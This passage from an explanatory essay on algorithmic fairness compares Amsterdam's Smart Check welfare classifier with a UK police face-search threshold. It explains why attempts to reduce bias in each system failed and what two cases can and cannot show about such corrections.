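One likely reason is that the systems differed in usefulness. Amsterdam's Smart Check found problem applications no better than caseworkers did, so the city lost little by giving it up, and after the child care scandal it risked a lot by continuing. Police forces, however, believed that the lower threshold helped them find suspects. Another likely reason is that officers noticed the missing leads at once and complained when the council raised the threshold, while the people whom the change protected had no way of knowing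 about it.

The corrections failed for different reasons. Amsterdam's reweighting passed its tests but did not produce equal results on live cases, perhaps because the applicants or the reviewers had changed. The higher police threshold apparently reduced bias, but failed because the people using the system would not accept the loss of leads. A better debiasing method might have helped Amsterdam. In the UK, a more accurate algorithm could reduce the number of leads lost at a fair setting, but somebody would still have to make the police keep that setting.

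Two cases can't show how often corrections fail. Both became widely known because something went wrong and journalists obtained the documents. Successful corrections attract less attention, though some exist, such as the improvements that followed the *Gender Shades* audit. The cases also don't show that human judgement is fairer than a classifier. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own, and the published UK tests did not compare the face search with other ways police find suspects.
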